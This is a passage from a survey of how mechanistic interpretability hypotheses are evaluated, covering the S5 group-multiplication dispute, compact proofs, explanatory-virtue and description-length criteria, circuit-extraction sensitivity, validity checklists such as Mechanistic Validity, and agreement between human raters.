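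Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying 1s and −1s. They proposed that each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular set, called a coset. One coset contains all the rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5. In a neuron that checks for this coset, each input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two contributions cancel out exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. There are 25 ways to pair an object with a position, and the results of all 25 checks identify the rearrangement.

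Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks, some of them on six objects. In more than 99% of the neurons, the values depended at least partly on cosets, and in most of these neurons they were almost constant within each coset. The team also tested a surprising prediction of the coset account. A neuron outputs zero for negative sums as well as for sums of zero, which makes it an unreliable detector, so a neuron that drops the minus sign instead should do better. When the researchers made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

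They also explained why the networks had seemed to multiply matrices. The number of cosets that two rearrangements share correlates with the diagonal total in Chughtai and colleagues' third step, so counting shared cosets produces similar output scores.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had both described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team did not explain how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander's team explained when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is when they don't. The size matters because a network would make mistakes if many of these sums were close to zero.

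The new account starts from a set of points that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. In one of S5's representations, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of points, so a complete circuit for this representation needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Any such neuron has both of the properties that the earlier teams found. The account also explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' results, networks learn another S5 representation much less often even though its matrices are the same size. That representation needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

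### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues did not rely on this argument alone. They compared the hypotheses with compact proofs, which turn a hypothesis about a mechanism into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis in a form that a program, called the verifier, can read. Wu and colleagues labelled each neuron with its representation and its set of points.
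2. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the hypothesis exactly.
3. For each input, it calculates a minimum for the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
4. It calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, assuming that everything the hypothesis leaves unexplained does as much damage as possible.
5. If the lead is larger than this worst-case difference, the real network must answer correctly. The share of inputs for which this holds is the guaranteed accuracy.
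6. The researchers record how much computation the verifier used, which is a measure of the length of the proof.

Suppose the right answer leads by 8 in the idealised network. If the real scores can shift this lead by at most 5, the real network must be right. If they can shift it by up to 10, the verifier has to count the input as a failure, even if the network answers correctly.

A valid verifier never guarantees more than the true accuracy, even when given a false hypothesis, so there is no advantage in overstating a hypothesis. With no hypothesis, a verifier can either guarantee 0% without any computation or find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input. A good hypothesis should give a high guarantee with much less computation than running every input. If the hypothesis about sets of points is true, the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so a single run is enough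 to check its accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and obtained these averages:

| Verifier | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Uses the coset hypothesis | 0% | Not reported |
| Uses the sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not have the predicted structure. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55% of networks without such deviations, but this figure is biased upward because the search for deviations started from the failures.

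The result favours the new account but doesn't refute the old ones. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for the coset hypothesis themselves and had to fill its gaps with worst-case assumptions. They acknowledge that some assumptions may have been too harsh, and that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against a hypothesis. They report no separate verifier for the matrix account, which doesn't specify how the crucial multiplication step works.

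A high guarantee is strong evidence for a hypothesis, and is harder to obtain than a successful intervention. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset hypothesis could not be true. The results were qualitatively the same, so the interventions would have supported a false hypothesis.

Researchers still use both vocabularies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes these networks as computing with a few representations that vary between training runs, while *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) looks for cosets inside networks that process long sequences. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for groups in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, an idealised form of training spreads neurons evenly over the representations, and a kind of majority vote among the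 representations determines the answer. The theorem doesn't cover S5, where the order matters.

### Proof length and tightness

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 makes its share of the attention about 3.4 times as large.

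Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's three pathways and check far fewer inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | About 2 million | 34.9% |

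Separating the pathways cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation saves much less computation and lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, because the explanation is only approximately true. At a fixed proof length, the guarantee was generally higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, as expected if the score measures faithfulness.

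One weakness of this score is that it partly measures the skill of whoever writes the proof. In the last row, the algebraic trick doubles the guarantee by giving a better estimate of the minimum of a sum, while the hypothesis about the mechanism stays the same. Two teams would therefore need equally good proofs to compare their hypotheses.

Nobody has yet made the method work for large language models. The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. A network contains many small deviations that look like noise, and in practice they mostly cancel out. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a verifier must allow for the case where they all add up in the worst direction. In an example from slides for a talk at the Topos Institute (2024), the largest difference within any row of a product of several matrices is about 1.8, but bounding the matrices one at a time guarantees only that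 it is below about 97. The gap grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Proofs also take a lot of human work because researchers have so far written them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and proposes building proofs from the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The Topos slides suggest having AI systems write the proofs, which looks more realistic now than it did in 2024.

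In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross said that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle, but he expected that researchers might have to alter a network so that it works systematically and not just on average. For example, a network may store many concepts in random directions that barely overlap. Proving that they barely overlap means comparing every pair, whereas directions chosen by a rule could come with a guarantee that takes little computation. A proof about the altered network would not automatically apply to the original.

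### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Compact proofs measure how accurate and how economical a hypothesis is, but scientists also value other properties in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with the dispute about S5 and ask which of two competing theories to prefer. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties that, they argue, make an explanation more likely to be true. It draws on four traditions:

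- Bayesian reasoning, in which a good explanation is one that gives the observed data a high probability and was plausible to begin with.
- The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as grounds for choosing a theory.
- The physicist David Deutsch, who wants explanations that are hard to vary. The myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter would work as well with any other goddess. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be replaced so easily.
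- The philosopher Carl Hempel, who with Paul Oppenheim described explanation as deduction from a general law.

The framework gives most of these properties a formula. In the table, E is the explanation and P a probability.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(data given E) |
| Precision | Expected value of log P(data given E) |
| Co-explanation | log P(all the data given E) − sum of log P(each item given E) |
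| Unification | Expected value of co-explanation |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) |
| Simplicity | Number of entities, number of bits in the description, or length of the shortest program that produces it (lower is better) |
| Hard to vary | No small edit to E increases log P(data given E) − complexity of E |

"Accuracy" here means the probability of the observations under an explanation, not the share of correct answers. Co-explanation measures how much more probable the explanation makes the observations by linking them. Suppose a hypothesis predicts that a model will give the same answer to two questions, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the model answers "yes" to both. The probability of this result is 1/2 under the hypothesis, but would be 1/4 if the two answers were unrelated. The hypothesis's co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit.

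Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important properties for choosing between explanations. They then rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and treats each group as a unit. The other three are sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. Three of their ratings are:

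| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a causal mechanism | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Can turn out false | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Appeals to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Compact proofs score well on being hard to vary, while clustering and sparse autoencoders score only moderately. An autoencoder's features can help reconstruct activations but have little effect on the model's output, so a researcher could change them without contradicting the model's behaviour. Circuits score badly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time, even when two tasks share components.

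The framework usefully lists what to look for, but it doesn't provide a common scale. Its simplest measure, the number of entities, depends on what counts as one. In the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects, a judge could count 26 heads, seven classes of heads or three steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit this problem and prefer to count bits. In earlier work on sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length instead of the number of active features, which gave them a principled way to choose how many features an autoencoder should have.

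Precision has a less obvious problem, which is that the formula doesn't specify which data to average over. Suppose one hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 90% and a vaguer one gives it 50%. If we average by assuming that each hypothesis is true, as described in the paper's text, the first scores −0.47 bits per answer and the vaguer one scores −1, so the first ranks higher. If we instead treat all possible answers as equally likely, which the formula also allows, the first scores −1.74 and ranks below the vaguer one, which still scores −1.

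Most of the formulas also need a probability for every observation, and hypotheses about mechanisms rarely supply one. For example, the hypothesis "these heads move names" does not determine how likely any particular output is, so someone has to assign probabilities before calculating a score.

The two researchers assigned the ratings using a written rubric with three levels for each virtue, not the formulas, and they report no independent raters. Jaburi also co-wrote Wu and colleagues' study, and so had helped develop one of the methods being rated. The rubric assesses methods rather than individual hypotheses, so it can't be used to determine whether the matrix account of S5 is better than the coset account. With a dozen virtues that can conflict, it may not yield an overall ranking of methods either.

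### Counting the cost in bits

The formula for being hard to vary does put two of the virtues, fit and simplicity, on one scale. With its sign reversed, it becomes a total cost:

Total bits = bits needed to state the hypothesis + bits needed to correct its predictions

The second term is −log₂ P(data given the hypothesis). If a hypothesis gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and that outcome occurs, recording it takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. If the other outcome occurs, recording it takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits, so a confident mistake adds far more bits than a confident correct prediction.

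Suppose researchers know, for 100 prompts, whether a model's reply contained a table. They compare three hypotheses, with invented lengths:

- A short rule takes 30 bits to state. For example, it might predict a table whenever the user compares three or more things. It is right 90 times and gives each prediction a confidence of 0.9.
- The same rule with exceptions, such as users who want a short answer, takes 25 bits more. It is right 98 times and has a confidence of 0.98.
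- A lookup table simply lists all 100 results, at one bit each.

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 30 | 46.9 | 76.9 |
| Rule with exceptions | 55 | 14.1 | 69.1 |
| Lookup table | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The exceptions cost 25 bits and save almost 33, so they are worth having. The lookup table makes no mistakes but comes last because it compresses nothing. (A stricter account would also charge the two rules for stating their confidence, but the charge would be about the same for both.)

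The ranking depends on the language in which the researchers write the hypotheses. If another language has no short expression for "wants a short answer", the exceptions might take 10 more bits to state. The rule with exceptions would then come to 79.1 bits, and the short rule, at 76.9 bits, would rank first. Neither language is the correct one, so the researchers have to choose a language before they see the results, or check whether the order is the same in several reasonable languages.

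More data makes the choice of language less important. If both rules keep their success rates over 1,000 prompts, the short rule takes 499 bits in total. The rule with exceptions takes 196 bits in the first language and 206 in the second, so it ranks higher in both. In general, switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation manual, while the bits needed to encode mistakes increase with every new output. A lead of a few bits on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that one rule is better.

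Theorists sometimes measure a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it, rather than by its length in a chosen language. But no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, and its length still depends on the choice of programming language.

### How the analyst's choices change the result

A ranking of circuits depends on the choice of language and also on how researchers extract the circuits before comparing them. Extraction involves many decisions that could reasonably go either way.

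In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these decisions matter for GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. The preregistered study varied seven choices, including the search method, type of ablation, performance metric and sample of prompts, using only options from published software. A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, many components", of the kind that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

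The main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations of settings lead to different statements. If six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a statement.

| What all analysts have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Only the model, the task and the software | 73.2% |
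| Also the sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Also the type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Also the performance metric | 59.4% |
| Also the circuit's size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Each row after the first fixes only the choice it names. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers and accounted for 41% of the total. The second most common placed it in the late layers and accounted for 28%. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if at least 80% of defensible settings lead to it, or a higher share if the regulator prefers. No statement came close to 80% at the level of detail used here.

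The circuits themselves were also very different, with the median pair sharing only 4% of its connections. Makou and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that circuits with different connections could still belong to the same mechanism. Mahale tested for this by checking whether two circuits gave correct answers on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of the examples, but almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit was right.

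The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, the smallest size allowed. These circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, roughly as often as guessing between the two names would, and few researchers would publish one as an explanation. The rule for choosing a circuit's size also rejected more than half of all combinations, and did so unevenly, so one metric supplied 52% of the statements. The 27.1% figure is a better guide to disagreement about where the behaviour is located. The circuits were also more consistent than random ones of equal size, so the searches do find something. It is unknown whether larger models would give similar results.

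Even a tie-breaking rule can determine a conclusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The two lists scored 0.666 on the overlap measure that Makou and colleagues used, or about eight shared heads out of ten, so the models seemed to use largely the same heads.

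But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head. A comparison of groups of connections gave an overlap of 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

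Other conclusions in the same study were more robust. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, from three different starting points, and ranked them by circuit size under three definitions of a circuit. Under each definition, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. Under one definition, though, it changed when they lowered the limit on the circuit's performance loss from 0.08 to 0.04. A claim that one circuit is larger than another may therefore hold across choices of method that change exactly which components the circuit contains, but researchers still need to test it under several settings.

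### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by testing their methods on systems whose workings they already know. An early example is FIND, a benchmark released in 2023, for which researchers at MIT wrote a collection of functions on numbers and text. An interpretability method has to describe each function after trying inputs of its choice, and the researchers can compare its description with the truth. Language models often got the general behaviour right but missed local details, such as a small range of inputs on which a function behaved differently. FIND tests behavioural hypotheses, since the method has access only to inputs and outputs.

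To test mechanistic hypotheses, researchers need networks with a known mechanism. Tracr (2023) translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. These weights look very unlike those of an ordinary network, so a method may succeed on them and fail elsewhere. InterpBench (2024) trains networks to carry out a known circuit, which gives them more natural weights. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) adds ordinary language models. Nobody knows their true circuits, so the benchmark has to score methods on them by faithfulness, which requires choices about how to measure it.

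The two teams studying S5 disagreed about how the networks worked, even though mathematicians understand S5 completely and both teams could examine every weight and every input. Knowing the task does allow sharper predictions, however. Some of the proofs in Sheng and Fu's benchmark need one logical rule and others combine several, and the researchers know which are which. They could therefore identify the components that are in the circuit for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the separate rules. If these components help to combine rules, removing them should damage only the combined proofs. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, removing them reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

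## Checklists that combine criteria from several disciplines

No single score has been enough to identify the right hypothesis about a network, so some researchers combine several kinds of test in a checklist. Many of the tests come from older sciences that also study mechanisms nobody can observe directly. The most detailed checklist, Mechanistic Validity, is an online framework dated May 2026 for judging claims that a particular part of a model performs a particular computation. It draws on philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory.

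### What other sciences lend

Falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a claim has scientific content only if some observation would count against it. Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science* page applies this idea by requiring researchers to name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence. For example, they might commit to rejecting a circuit if its interchange intervention accuracy on reworded prompts falls below 0.10. Without such a threshold, they can explain away any result, for instance by calling a circuit with a low score "distributed".

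Philosophers and psychologists also want claims to concern a coherent construct. A construct is something researchers infer but cannot observe, such as intelligence. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct is valid only if it has lawful connections to other constructs and to measurements. Researchers can observe where an attention head in GPT-2 attends, but "name mover" is a construct, so they have to specify what a head must do to count as one. Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, are a well-connected construct. They have a characteristic attention pattern, depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, and appear during a sudden change in the training loss. Researchers can test each connection separately.

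Registering a prediction in advance means less in a study of a neural network than in a drug trial. The results of a drug trial don't exist when doctors register their prediction, whereas anyone can download GPT-2, run the experiment in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* reduces this problem by having researchers register the prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on models they have not used before.

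Neuroscientists test whether a brain region is necessary for a function by studying damage to it, and whether it is sufficient by stimulating it. A region can be necessary without performing the function itself, just as a factory needs its power line even though the line doesn't assemble anything. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to region B does the reverse. GPT-2 has another well-studied circuit, which completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. If disabling the name circuit harms only the name task and disabling the year circuit harms only the year task, neither is a general-purpose part that both tasks need.

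Patients often recover some abilities after brain damage as the brain reorganises, so Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* is wrong to claim that brains cannot adapt to damage. It contrasts them with networks, which it says never get the chance to adapt. An ablated network's weights do stay the same, and the only compensation comes from components that react within the same run, such as GPT-2's backup name movers. Networks also allow experiments that no neurologist could do. Researchers can damage a thousand identical copies in a thousand different ways, so a missing double dissociation is harder to excuse. They can also train the behaviour out of a copy and check whether the heads in the circuit lose their structure, though they rarely do.

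Pharmacologists measure a drug's effect at many doses. Researchers can do the same for a network by varying the strength of an intervention and recording both its intended effect and its side effects. Mechanistic Validity illustrates this with invented figures for adding a direction meant to help verbs agree with their subjects to a model's activations. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

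| Strength | Accuracy on agreement | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 18.4 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 18.7 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 19.1 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 21.3 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 26.7 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 41.2 |

Accuracy stops rising at a strength of about 5, just as the damage to ordinary text becomes noticeable. Someone who tried only a strength of 20 would see a six-point improvement in a model that had become much worse at everything else.

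A selectivity index divides the effect on the target by the effect on everything else. At a strength of 2, the index is (69.2 − 62.1) ÷ (19.1 − 18.4), or about 10, which is the framework's borderline for a selective drug. But the calculation divides percentage points of accuracy by units of perplexity, so writing accuracy as a fraction would change the index to about 0.1. Pharmacologists usually compare two concentrations in the same unit, so their cut-offs have no obvious meaning here. The analogy is also imperfect because a drug may never reach its target. An ablation always does, but it removes everything a head does, not only the computation under study.

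Measurement theory developed around psychological tests and treats every score as a true value plus error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. Calibration places a score on a scale with known reference points. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page lists published GPT-2 Small circuits that keep 87% of the model's performance on the name task, about 89% on the year task and 93% on subject–verb agreement. The name circuit's 87% is ordinary compared with the other two, although the three figures use different metrics.

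A method can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check that applies well to circuits. Results from two methods applied to the same circuit should be more alike than results from one method applied to two different circuits. If activation patching picks out nearly the same attention heads for every task, its results reflect the method more than the tasks.

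Psychologists cannot repeat a test under identical conditions, because people remember having taken it. A network with fixed weights has no memory of earlier runs, so repeating a test exactly gives practically the same score, and that agreement is almost worthless as evidence of reliability. It is more useful to measure how much the score changes when researchers vary the prompts or settings. Differences between training runs are a source of error for a claim about a model's design, but not for a claim about one set of weights, because each retrained copy is a different model.

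### Five types of validity

The Mechanistic Validity framework sorts 27 criteria into five types. According to the framework's *The Five Validity Types*, four of these types go back to Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell's 1979 work on experimental design, and the framework adds the fifth, the interpretive type.

| Type | What has to be established | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The claim concerns a coherent, well-defined thing | Falsifiability, structural plausibility, task specificity, minimality, agreement between independent methods |
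| Internal | The component carries out the computation and doesn't just take part in it | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency, control of side effects |
| External | The effect is large and selective, and holds elsewhere | Intervention reach, graded response, selectivity, size of effect, robustness, presence in other model families |
| Measurement | The scores are trustworthy | Reliability, comparability across models, separation from baselines, sensitivity, calibration, measuring the intended thing |
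| Interpretive | The wording matches the evidence | Stated level of description, evidence that suits this level, a coherent account, exclusion of rivals, honest scope |

Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* page gives a one-line pass condition for each criterion. Necessity, for example, requires that ablating the component harms the behaviour under at least two ablation methods. Separation from baselines requires a score that clearly exceeds those of random directions and of an untrained model. A hypothesis has a type of validity only if it meets every criterion for that type.

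The order in which the criteria are checked also matters. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* starts with construct validity, then moves through measurement, internal, external and interpretive validity. If random directions score 0.44, an interchange accuracy of 0.48 is little evidence of a causal effect, so the measurement has to be checked before drawing a causal conclusion.

The framework assigns each hypothesis to one of five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated or validated. It has no total score, and a hypothesis counts as no stronger than its weakest dimension. This prevents extensive evidence on necessity from hiding a complete lack of evidence about other models. It also means the framework does not rank rival hypotheses. None of the 27 criteria concerns whether a reader can understand the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues include this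 as one of the five dimensions in their evaluation framework, alongside attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity.

The website lists no author or institution, and the only known applications of the framework are by its own makers. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* rates 13 published claims, two as validated within a limited scope, one as triangulated, seven as causally suggestive and three as proposed. Both validated claims concern toy networks. One is that a small transformer does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) with a particular algorithm. The other explains how a network can pack more features into its activations than it has dimensions.

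The framework is still unfinished in places. According to the page on the five validity types, no published paper has reached the validated tier. That page also ranks "mechanistically supported" above "triangulated", whereas Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* reverses that order. The bibliography gives the wrong title for the paper in which Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted alignment maps make causal abstraction trivial.

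### The verdict on the GPT-2 circuit

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit gives one rating for each type of validity.

| Type | Strongest criterion | Weakest criterion | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Structural plausibility: the name movers' weights have a copying structure | Task specificity: nobody had tried the circuit on related tasks | Partial |
| Internal | Necessity and sufficiency: the circuit alone keeps 87% of the right name's lead | Specificity and control of side effects | Causally suggestive |
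| External | Size of effect | Intervention reach and presence in other model families | Weak |
| Measurement | Separation from baselines: the circuit clearly beats random components | Reliability and calibration: the 87% has no margin of error | Partial |
| Interpretive | Coherent account: the three steps fit the order of the layers | Exclusion of rivals: other circuits may do as well | Strong |

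The overall verdict is "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". Its most useful part is the list of missing experiments. The makers drew a grid for a double dissociation, with three circuits to disable and four tasks to measure, but could fill only one of the 12 cells. They also cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) as finding that the 87% falls below 50% under other methods of ablation. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* treats sufficiency that depends on the method as a reason to move a hypothesis down a tier, so it is generous to describe this one as "approaching" the next tier up.

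Other rules would put the circuit lower still. A hypothesis cannot rise above the bottom tier, "proposed", unless the researchers registered in advance what would refute it and gave a confidence interval for its score. The case study acknowledges that Wang and colleagues did neither, but it places their circuit one tier higher. The rule about the weakest dimension doesn't settle which tier the circuit belongs in, because "weak", "partial" and "causally suggestive" are not points on one scale.

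The assessment also treats one number as the result of two different experiments. Wang and colleagues found that the right name's lead stays at 87% of its original size when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The grid lists 87% as the drop in performance from ablating the circuit itself. That drop can't be inferred from the first experiment, because a backup mechanism may take over when the circuit is gone.

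The assessment uses later research inconsistently. It counts work from 2024 and 2025 against the circuit, but lists the circuit's development during training and its presence in Pythia models as untested or unknown, even though a 2024 study of Pythia models by Tigges and colleagues had examined both. A fair audit has to judge either the original paper alone or everything known about the hypothesis at the time of the audit.

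### Other standards from 2026

Lee and colleagues use only three criteria and tie each to a practical purpose. An explanation must be falsifiable before developers can use it to repair a fault. It must be reproducible before auditors can use it to detect bad reasoning behind a good answer. And it must be predictive before anyone can use it to foresee new failures. They rate four families of methods:

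| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which pass every decision through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Reading attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, but this guarantees little, because they also give consistent results on networks with random weights. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the neuron in their translation example, since both readings, doctors and men, may be reproducible on text like the training data. The table's ratings apply to whole methods, so they can't be used to choose between hypotheses about a particular neuron.

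Another standard is that researchers should disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that the causal claim about the GPT-2 circuit depends on at least three. The circuit must include every pathway that the model uses for the task, patching must not activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the right name's lead over the wrong one must be a good measure of the behaviour. They want researchers to list such assumptions in a numbered section, justify them, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

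They audited ten well-known papers and found no such section in any. Six papers discussed assumptions in part and four not at all. None included a proper test of falsifiability, though three had some sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the cause, three did so with caveats, and two, both critiques of methods, distinguished the score from the cause. In one of these critiques, Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed why the distinction matters. Patching a supposedly correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

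Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is. But the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on them. Disclosure lets readers test an assumption, and the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) doubt that one round of peer review can settle whether a hypothesis is sound. Their main example is the dispute over S5, in which both conflicting papers had passed peer review. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time. Users would turn the lessons into guidelines, and an auditing system would track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If a later experiment undermined an assumption, readers could find every claim that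 relied on it.

The first guidelines would be simple. An auditor would check for cherry-picked examples by confirming that the researchers used random or complete data and reported failures. The auditor would also look for a sanity check against random models or scrambled labels. Lan and colleagues point to precedents such as MIAME, a minimum reporting standard for gene-expression experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence. They prefer adaptable minimum requirements to a fixed list, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

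A report can satisfy all these standards on paper even if the code behind it did something else. MechEvalAgent, which *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces, is a system of AI agents that examines the code and data as well as the report. It checks three properties:

- coherence, or whether the claims match the experiments and their results;
- reproducibility, or whether an agent that repeats the work gets the same results and reaches the same conclusions;
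- generalisability, or whether the finding holds beyond the original case.

Another agent checks the replication itself for invented results and for material taken from outside sources. The developers applied the system to 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. In a short companion post, *MechEvalAgent*, they say they aim to "verify the science, not just the story". Rerunning code is a good way to catch a number that the experiment never produced, but it can't show that the experiment was badly designed, because a faithful replication will repeat the flaw.

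### Whether judges agree

A formal checklist isn't objective if two careful people can apply it to the same hypothesis and reach different verdicts. Nobody has published figures on how often people agree when they apply the 27 criteria of Mechanistic Validity. The framework has a page on inter-rater reliability, *F06 — Inter-Rater Reliability*, but its "raters" are algorithms that search for circuits. Agreement between these algorithms is evidence about where a circuit's boundary lies, not about whether two auditors mean the same thing by "partial".

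The best evidence on human judges comes from Lin and Liu, who had two people independently classify 30 papers with the same written rules. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the two people judged | Observed agreement | κ |
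|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it has a test of falsifiability | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether it treats a score as proof of a cause | 77% | 0.43 |

The 57% agreement on disclosure is only modestly higher than the 42% or so expected by chance. When another person recoded the 30 papers, their disclosure labels matched the earlier settled ones barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08). The researchers counted either 19 or 26 papers as treating a score as proof of a cause, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

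Lin and Liu say the low agreement on disclosure supports their proposal, since papers with a labelled section on assumptions would be easier to classify. That is plausible, but vague classification rules would have produced the same disagreement. The two people classifying the papers also saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether the main text had a labelled section on assumptions. Their finding that none of the 30 papers had one therefore adds little to the audit of ten.

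Checklists can also reach different verdicts because they define the same word differently. Lin and Liu found no test of falsifiability in Wang and colleagues' paper on the GPT-2 circuit. Mechanistic Validity gives the same paper an "implicit pass" for falsifiability because its predictions were concrete enough to fail. Both judgements are defensible, since the first is about whether the researchers reported a test and the second is about whether a test is possible.

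### Thresholds and gaming

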